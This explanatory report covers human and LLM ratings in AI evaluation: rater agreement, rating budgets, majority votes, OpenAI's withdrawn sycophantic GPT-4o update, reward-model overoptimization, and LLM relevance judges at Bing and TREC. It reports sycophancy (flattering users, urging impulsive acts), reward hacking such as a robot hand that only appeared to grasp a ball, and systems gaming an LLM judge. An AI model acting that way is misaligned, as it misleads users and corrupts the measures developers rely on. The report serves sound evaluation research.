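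They would agree fairly often even if they never read the answers. Each rater chose safe 55 times out of 100. If they had picked labels at random at that rate, both would have chosen safe 30.25% of the time (0.55 × 0.55) and unsafe 20.25% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so they would have agreed 50.5% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

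A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would give a kappa of about 0.45, assuming chance agreement of 50%.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. For *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, two people made 436 pass-or-fail decisions about how well the agents had met shoppers' requests. They agreed on 97.5% of the decisions, but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply chance agreement of about 96%, as would happen if both people passed about 98% of the items. With so few failures, kappa depends on a small number of decisions, so it is best read alongside the raw agreement rate.

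Neither figure shows whether a comparison of two models is reliable, meaning that repeating it with different items and raters would give the same winner. Raters who often disagree can still produce a reliable result if there are enough of them, because many of their errors cancel out.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one rater judge each of 1,000 items, or 20 raters judge each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice. The researchers built a simulator because few datasets have enough ratings to test every split.

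They fitted it to five sets of human labels. One came from *DICES Dataset*, for which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The other four covered toxic comments, offensive text, and two questions about job-related tweets.

For each simulated item, the simulator sets the probability of each label, such as a 70% chance that a person calls a comment toxic. It draws both the raters' labels and model A's labels from these probabilities, so A imitates people perfectly. It draws model B's labels from distorted probabilities, so B is worse by design. It then scores both models against the raters. To test whether A's lead could be due to chance, it shuffles the two models' labels together and repeats the comparison many times. A's lead counts as statistically significant if a lead at least that large appears in no more than 5% of these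 repeats.

The researchers tried nine budgets, from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 raters per item. They also scored the models in several ways. Accuracy is how often a model's label matches the raters' most common one. Total variation measures how far the distribution of a model's labels is from the distribution of the raters' labels. If 60% of the raters' labels for a comment are "toxic" and 80% of the model's are, the total variation is 20 percentage points.

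The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result at one level of distortion, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
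| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 (5 possible labels) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 (12 possible labels) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

AI researchers usually collect one to five ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that this is often too few, and that capturing the spread of opinion often takes more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well between items and raters. Comparisons based on accuracy mostly worked best with one or two raters per item. The exception was the Jobs question with 12 possible labels, probably because one person's choice among 12 is a poor guide to the most popular label.

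Some of the best splits cover very few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and with 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. This can work in the simulator because B is worse across all items. A real chatbot might be good at recipes and bad at drug doses, and a test of eight questions could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of error, and could not afford to collect real ratings to check their results.

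The best number of raters for detecting a difference may also not be the best one for measuring its size. At the total variation budgets in the table, the researchers got the narrowest confidence intervals for A's lead with only one to eight raters per item.

The 1,000 figure also depends on how different the models are, because a smaller difference takes more ratings to detect. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations with numerical scores. On one common measure, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

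Both simulators treat every rating as independent, but real raters usually judge many items. A strict rater is likely to be strict about all of them, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 ratings from different people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they resampled real ratings. In the Toxicity dataset, each rater judged comments in batches of 20. When the researchers took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

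### Why the best split depends on the measure

To calculate accuracy, a developer needs only the majority label for each item. Suppose that 80% of people would choose that label. A single rater then gives it 80% of the time, and a majority of five raters gives it 94% of the time. Using five raters makes the labels more trustworthy, but 1,000 ratings then cover only 200 items instead of 1,000.

Now suppose model A matches the true majority on 90% of items, model B matches it on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. With one rater for each of 1,000 items, errors in the labels shrink A's expected lead from 10 points to 6, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1.6 points. With five raters for each of 200 items, the expected lead is 8.8 points, but the standard error is 3.6. The lead is 3.7 times the standard error with one rater per item and 2.5 times with five,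 so one rater per item is better.

The same is true of a simple average, such as the win rate in a side-by-side test. Suppose N prompts each get K ratings from independent raters, for a total budget of B = N × K. The variance of the win rate (the square of its standard error) is:

(V_prompts + V_raters ÷ K) ÷ N = (K × V_prompts + V_raters) ÷ B

V_prompts measures how much people's average preference varies between prompts, and V_raters measures how much individual raters vary on the same prompt. With B fixed, a larger K can only increase the variance. A developer who wants only an overall win rate should therefore have one rater judge each prompt.

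*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result from real ratings. The rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each.

Measuring the spread of opinion is different because one rater can't show any spread. Suppose 60% of people consider an answer unsafe. Model A correctly predicts 60%, and model B predicts 80%. The table shows how far each prediction is, on average, from the percentage that a group of raters would give:

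| Raters per answer | Model A's average distance | Model B's average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | 44 points |
| 5 | 17 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 20 points |

With one rater, the observed percentage is always 0 or 100, so B's more extreme prediction is closer on average, even though A's is exactly right. Testing more answers like this one would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. With five raters, A's prediction is closer, but it still appears to be 17 points off. It takes many more raters to bring the measured distances close to the true ones, which are 0 for A and 20 for B.

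### Error or information

Some disagreement among raters is error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. People also sometimes disagree with themselves over time, as Pandita and Homan (2026) note in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*. And if four in ten raters miss a mistake about the maximum dose of a drug, they have made an error rather than expressed a different perspective.

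Disagreement is harder to dismiss when it varies with raters' backgrounds. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to study this kind of disagreement. They recruited raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

Latine raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. But when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular response, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least, though there were only 13 multiracial raters.

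These results concern agreement within groups, so they don't show which groups found more conversations unsafe. The Toxicity dataset has more direct evidence of such differences. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random comments as toxic.

Differences like these can make a majority label depend on whom the vendor hired. Suppose 30% of one group and 80% of another consider a conversation unsafe. If the first group makes up four-fifths of the raters, 40% of all raters choose unsafe and the majority label is safe. If the groups are the same size, 55% choose unsafe and the majority label becomes unsafe. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would make either result more stable, but it wouldn't show which proportions are right.

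One response is to write detailed guidelines and ask raters to apply them regardless of their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues tested this by giving 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The group asked whether they personally found each post hateful had an average agreement of 73.9% and a multi-rater kappa of 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 72.5% and 0.15. The group given detailed guidelines reached 93.7% and 0.78.

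A company that moderates posts needs this consistency to apply the same policy to everyone. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the policy and object to it. If raters still disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revision. Google takes this approach in its search handbook, where it tells raters to set aside their personal taste.

High agreement is only evidence that raters are applying the same rule. Twenty raters can all apply a bad rule the same way, and the people who write the rule may overlook a minority's objections.

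A developer who wants to know how the public would react to a chatbot's joke needs to see the spread of opinion, and guidelines that remove disagreement would remove that information. But Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, all from the population of interest. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Even with that many raters, researchers may be unable to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless mistake.

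So a single answer makes sense for facts and for applying a company's policy, but questions about what people find offensive or helpful need the full spread of ratings. Many chatbot ratings involve both kinds of question. If a developer stores every rating separately, it can still calculate a majority vote later, but it can't recover the individual ratings if it keeps only the majority label.

### What a majority vote discards before training

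A majority vote gives a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split the same label. A model trained on these labels can't learn which questions divided the raters.

Keeping only the majority's choice can exaggerate a weak preference under InstructGPT's reward model formula. Suppose 60% of people prefer friendly answers to plain ones. If the developer trains on individual comparisons, the reward model learns to score friendly answers log(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41 higher. If five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the friendly answer wins 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.77. With 101 raters per pair, it wins 98% of the time and the gap is about 3.9. Public opinion is the same in all three cases, but the last gap corresponds to a near-unanimous preference. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, which largely avoided this problem.

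A majority vote also hides who disagreed. If a fifth of the raters belong to a group that objects to a certain kind of joke, the rest can outvote them every time, and the training file will not show the objection. An auditor could find the pattern only if the developer had kept each individual rating with an identifier for the rater. Public datasets often omit these identifiers.

Developers can instead train a model on the percentage of raters who chose each label, or train it to predict each rater's judgements separately. Röttger and colleagues cite research on detecting abusive language in which models that learned from individual raters better predicted even the single combined label.

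## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the limits of training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version in a test liked it on average, but some of the company's own testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people.

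Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes it as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people judging them instead of improving the answers. Besides flattering users, the updated ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### What changed in training

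OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Its teams often test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update changed how the model handled user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. It included an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings came from ordinary users reacting to their own conversations, not from paid raters following guidelines. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour answers that agree with them.

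OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7. The thumbs signal adds 0.2 to the flattering answer, and some other change adds another 0.2. The candid answer scores higher with either change alone, by 1.0 to 0.9, but the flattering answer scores higher with both, by 1.1 to 1.0.

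OpenAI didn't identify the primary signal, so paid raters' comparisons may or may not have been part of it.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A later experiment makes this more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to get them to agree with dubious claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The users were invented, so these figures don't show how often memory increases sycophancy in practice.

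### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations on fixed sets of tasks such as maths, coding and chat. It then gives the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the product. The update's offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

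The warnings came from experienced model designers whom OpenAI had asked to test the model. These testers talk to each new version and judge whether it behaves as the company intends, a process OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some worried about the change in tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call" and concluded that its testers had noticed a problem that the other tests had missed.

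The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode.

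Restoring the old model fixed the product but not the training method, which could have produced another flatterer in the next update. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to discourage sycophancy. Its second post added several changes to the launch process:

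- tests for sycophancy before each launch
- formal reviews in which problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a launch
- more weight for the testers' impressions
- in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback
- announcements of even subtle updates, with their known limitations

### How optimisation first helps and then hurts

A reward signal can mislead even when its weights are well chosen, because a reward model only approximates what people value. Early in training, the answers it scores highly tend to be better. As training continues, more of the gains in score come from the reward model's mistakes.

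Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores from InstructGPT's reward model as the true quality of an answer. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

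One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. True quality followed this formula:

true quality = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model usually writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical distance. a reflects how much optimisation helps at the start, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's mistakes outweigh that benefit.

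Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1, and the reward model's own score simply equals d:

| Distance d | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

True quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. When d reaches 10, the answers are no better than at the start, but a developer who watched only the reward model's score would think they were the best so far.

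These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In best-of-n sampling, d grows very slowly. It is about 1.4 for the best of 16 answers, 2.4 for the best of 1,000, and 3.2 for the best of 60,000, the largest number tested. Reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers. With small reward models, quality can peak much earlier. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

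Gao and colleagues think the decline mostly comes from answers that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after the extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the decline, because with ordinary noise true quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score.

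*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons. Answers again improved and then got worse, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments produced no explicit formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. A developer therefore can't use those experiments to calculate how many ratings it needs to buy to delay the decline.

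The 2022 experiments also leave out raters' mistakes, because they used the large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A more accurate model of the raters' judgements wouldn't have helped, because the raters had been fooled.

The GPT-4o update looks more like the robot hand than like the formula. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have accurately reflected what users liked. If so, training on a better model of their approval might have produced more skilful flattery.

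### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

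Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Even a small preference for agreement can matter, because reinforcement learning can add agreement to every answer, not just the few where it would appear by chance.

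The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested how people and a reward model rated answers that endorsed them. The reward model had been used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, and was itself trained on both human and automatic ratings. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the user's mistake did much better, but the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

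This test was deliberately difficult, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each one with the fuller correction, and their task was also difficult because they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so raters' preferences can't fully explain it.

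Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question with three datasets, including the one from Anthropic. They objected that agreement is often right, because a user who says something true should be told so. Their automatic grader therefore recorded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

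The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Many pairs were ties.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
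| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The results weaken the idea that people simply like being agreed with. In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement was justified, and Community Alignment shows hardly any preference for it. But Chatbot Arena shows a large preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Of the three groups of judges, its voters are the most similar to the ChatGPT users who rated answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the GPT-4o update did badly on this kind of question. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to the judges alone.

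### Confident wording

Raters can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers sound authoritative and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, another scored their overall quality, and a third scored how assertive they were. The researchers also carefully checked a sample for errors themselves.

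| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers got the order exactly backwards. The authoritative answers contained the most errors and seemed to contain the fewest. The cautious ones seemed the worst and were the best, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. (These figures leave out answers that refused the request.)

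The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking each pair of answers for seven kinds of error, which is less than three minutes' work at the median pay across the experiments of just over £13 an hour.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that tone caused the high scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Some evidence also suggests that training on ratings exaggerates the effect. Meta's Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

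### Testing a model on the ratings that trained it

Biases like these are most dangerous when the same kind of rating both trains a model and tests it. Suppose ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up to 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and flattery adds 10 points to either figure. The current version of a chatbot is correct 90% of the time and flatters in 10% of its answers. Its approval rate is:

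0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 59%

After training on thumbs, the new version is correct only 85% of the time but flatters in 80% of its answers:

0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 65%

Approval has gone up by six points and accuracy has gone down by five.

OpenAI's process for the April update had this weakness because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as one of its reward signals and as a measure in the A/B test. The test's other two measures, side-by-side choices and usage, also reflect whether people like a product. Oard similarly accused Google of teaching to the test with its search ratings.

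Approval ratings still provide some information after a developer trains a model on them. If approval falls even though the model was trained to increase it, something has probably gone badly wrong. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, since better answers and better flattery can both cause it.

### Remedies

Collecting new ratings as the model changes, as Meta did for Llama 2, reduces over-optimisation. But if raters like flattery, each new batch of ratings will train the reward model to score it highly.

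Testing with separate raters, as OpenAI did with its held-out contractors for InstructGPT, can't reveal a preference that both groups share. Hiring more raters helps only if most of them would spot that a flattering answer is false, because adding votes makes the more common view more likely to win.

Changing who judges and what they judge may help more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters. They also suggest checking how often the training data rewards agreement with false claims and rebalancing the data before training.

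Replacing people with an automatic rater doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In another experiment, the same researchers chose 20 attractive qualities, such as empathy, that were likely to encourage unwarranted agreement, and had a language model write grading criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to display the 20 qualities showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of its answers, compared with 36.9% when it was trained towards their opposites.

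Experts with more time can catch errors that ordinary raters miss. In the experiment on confident wording, the researchers found an error rate nearly five times as high as the crowdworkers did for answers written without special instructions. The researchers weren't neutral, since they knew what they were testing, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Experts are too expensive to judge hundreds of thousands of training comparisons, but a developer could ask them to check a few hundred answers that ordinary raters had approved, which would show how far to trust the rest.

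Factual checks are better still where they apply, because a charming tone doesn't affect whether a date is correct. They are less useful when someone asks whether to quit a job or cut off a relative. For questions like these, a developer can test whether the chatbot's answer depends on what the user wants to hear. Sharma and colleagues did this without having to judge how good an argument was. They asked chatbots to comment on an argument, then asked again about the same argument after adding "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments became more positive or more negative to match.

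Any of these checks can lose its independence if a developer trains on it. A model rewarded for passing this test might learn to ignore "I really like the argument" but still flatter someone who says they spent all weekend on it. The developer therefore needs to keep some tests out of training and avoid using the same ones too often to choose between versions of the model.

The remaining remedy is to let testers block a launch based on their impressions. OpenAI said it would do this "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The testers' judgement was valuable in April because they were looking for faults and nobody had trained the model to please them. But impressions also produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. More than two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken, and a company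 that cancelled every update they objected to would lose a fifth of its good ones.

The company could instead delay a launch until someone has investigated the objection. In this example, it would delay 26 updates and avoid 8 bad launches. An investigation needn't take long. When OpenAI's testers said the tone was off, someone could have given both versions of ChatGPT the same bad business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared the replies.

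## Language models as raters: Bing's relevance labels and what followed

A developer that can't afford enough human ratings can have a language model rate instead. Microsoft began doing this for its search engine, Bing, in late 2022. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that GPT-4 labelled the relevance of search results more accurately than Microsoft's contractors or employees did, at a small fraction of the cost.

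### Searchers' own judgements as the standard

To show that a model was more accurate than raters, Microsoft needed a standard that didn't come from raters, so it used the judgements of the people who had typed the queries. Employees and contractors tagged results as good, neutral or bad during ordinary searches, and members of the public sent feedback. These people knew what they wanted and could see the whole results page. Microsoft also recorded a description of what each person was looking for.

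The collection contained about 2.5 million pairs of results from about fifty countries, and in each pair the searcher had preferred one result. A labeller gets a pair right by giving the preferred result the higher score.

This standard can expose mistakes that raters share. Suppose people search for the name of a small charity because they want its website, but crowd workers assume they want news about it. The workers will underrate the website. But Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a distracting caption or an unreliable page can mislead searchers too.

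The table compares four kinds of labeller at Bing, with typical crowd workers as the baseline.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Time to get labels | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Hours | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

The model was only slightly more accurate than employees, and Microsoft gave no margin of error. But Microsoft could get 160 labels from the model for the price of one from an employee, so it could label many more results and detect smaller differences between versions of Bing.

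The model's labels may be less accurate for ordinary queries. Thomas and colleagues expected accuracy to fall without a description of what the searcher wanted, and people don't normally type one.

### How much the wording mattered

Microsoft kept Bing's best prompt private but tested similar ones on a public TREC collection from 2004. The trained assessors who labelled the documents had also written the queries.

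The researchers prompted GPT-4 to imagine writing a report on the subject. It was to give a page a 2 if the page was mainly about the subject or had vital information, a 1 if it had any other usable information, and a 0 otherwise. They tested 32 versions of the prompt by including or omitting five optional parts. Across these versions, GPT-4's agreement with the assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64. Two groups of trained assessors in an earlier TREC study had a kappa of 0.52.

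The most useful addition to the prompt was an instruction to score the page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score, which raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Asking the model to simulate five raters lowered kappa by 0.13, and telling the model it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04. The researchers had expected both to help.

They then reworded the best version in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One of the better rewrites replaced "highly relevant, very helpful for this query" with "great match", among other changes, but its wording gave no sign that it would do better.

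A developer can still choose a prompt sensibly by testing several against labels it trusts. The researchers repeatedly picked the rewording that did best on half of the documents and tested it on the other half, where it beat the original wording 989 times out of 1,000.

However, a good kappa on a test sample can be misleading. One-third of the 3,000 documents in this sample were irrelevant, and the assessors agreed with 94% of the best prompt's "relevant" labels. The published figures imply that the model labeled 79% of the relevant documents and about 10% of the irrelevant ones as relevant. In the full collection, about 294,000 of the 311,000 judged documents were irrelevant. At the same rates, the model would label about 29,700 irrelevant documents and only 13,700 relevant ones as relevant, so more than two-thirds of its "relevant" labels would be wrong by the assessors' standard.

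### From labels to rankings of systems

Wrong labels don't necessarily produce a wrong ranking of search systems. If a model is too generous to every system's results, the best system may still come first. Researchers therefore rank the systems twice, once with human labels and once with the model's, and compare the rankings using a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

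A τ of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For 110 sets of results from the 2004 collection, Thomas and colleagues found a τ between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on how they scored the systems. A much older study of different data had found a τ of 0.94 between rankings from different human assessors.

The model was less reliable at finding the queries on which systems did worst, with a τ of 0.42 to 0.44. This matters because engineers study those queries to decide what to fix, as Google's engineers do with queries that have low IS scores.

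TREC tried the method in a live competition in 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which used UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Microsoft's method that runs on GPT-4o. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of results for 301 recent queries from Bing's logs. Human assessors labelled the pooled results for 27 of these queries in the traditional way, while UMBRELA labelled results for all 301.

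UMBRELA's labels were more lenient than the assessors'. For the 27 shared queries, the assessors labeled an average of 172 out of about 332 passages irrelevant, while UMBRELA labeled 108 irrelevant. Even so, the rankings of systems based on the two sets of labels had a τ of 0.89. The researchers also tried having people edit UMBRELA's labels, or judge only the passages it hadn't labeled irrelevant, but neither approach seemed to bring the rankings closer to the fully manual one. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace manual ones for measuring a system's overall performance.

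### How a high correlation can hide errors at the top

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had already found a τ of 0.86 using GPT-3.5 and warned against drawing that conclusion. After the TREC trial, two of them, Clarke and Dietz (2024), pointed out in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that the correlation was much weaker among the best systems. It was 0.51 among the top 20, which means that the two sets of labels put roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite order.

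These figures are compatible because most pairs are easy to order. Clarke and Dietz analysed 75 systems, which form 2,775 pairs, and many of those pairs match a strong system with a weak one. The top 20 form only 190 pairs. A judge could put the top 20 in exactly the reverse order, get every other pair right, and still score:

τ = (2,585 − 190) ÷ 2,775 = 0.86

But someone developing a new search method mostly needs to know whether it beats the best existing ones.

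Errors in the model's labels don't necessarily explain the τ of 0.51. The best systems were close together, and with only 27 queries the human ranking was uncertain too. Clarke and Dietz had no second group of assessors, so it isn't clear how well two groups of people would have agreed on the ranking of the same 20 systems.

Later trials have also reported high overall correlations. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a τ of 0.90 to 0.93 on two collections of documents. One of the tests compared 16 systems, enough that a judge could rank the top four in reverse order and still score 0.90.

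TREC used several models together as its automatic judge in 2025. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, consider it a reliable substitute for people when scoring whole systems, but less consistent on individual queries. On their main measure of ranking quality, human and automatic labels give the same top ten systems and the same best two. But 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten are ordered differently, which gives a τ of 0.51. The system that came fourth with human labels came eighth with automatic ones. The choice of queries may explain some of these differences, since people judged only 22 of the 105.

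### When the judge is also part of the system

Clarke and Dietz's deeper objection is that judging relevance and ranking results are the same task. A model that can label a page as relevant can also move it to the top of the results, which creates the problem Oard called "teaching to the test".

Suppose someone searches for how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the judge wrongly labels a shop selling tablecloths as highly relevant. A search engine built with the same model may put the shop first and score higher on this query than one that correctly puts it last.

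One team in the 2024 trial set out to demonstrate the problem. It had GPT-4o rate the results of 15 preliminary searches, then ranked them by those ratings. Its system placed fifth according to UMBRELA and 28th according to the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's labels, then scored the systems separately with UMBRELA's labels and with human labels.

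| Systems compared | τ with the original results | τ after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

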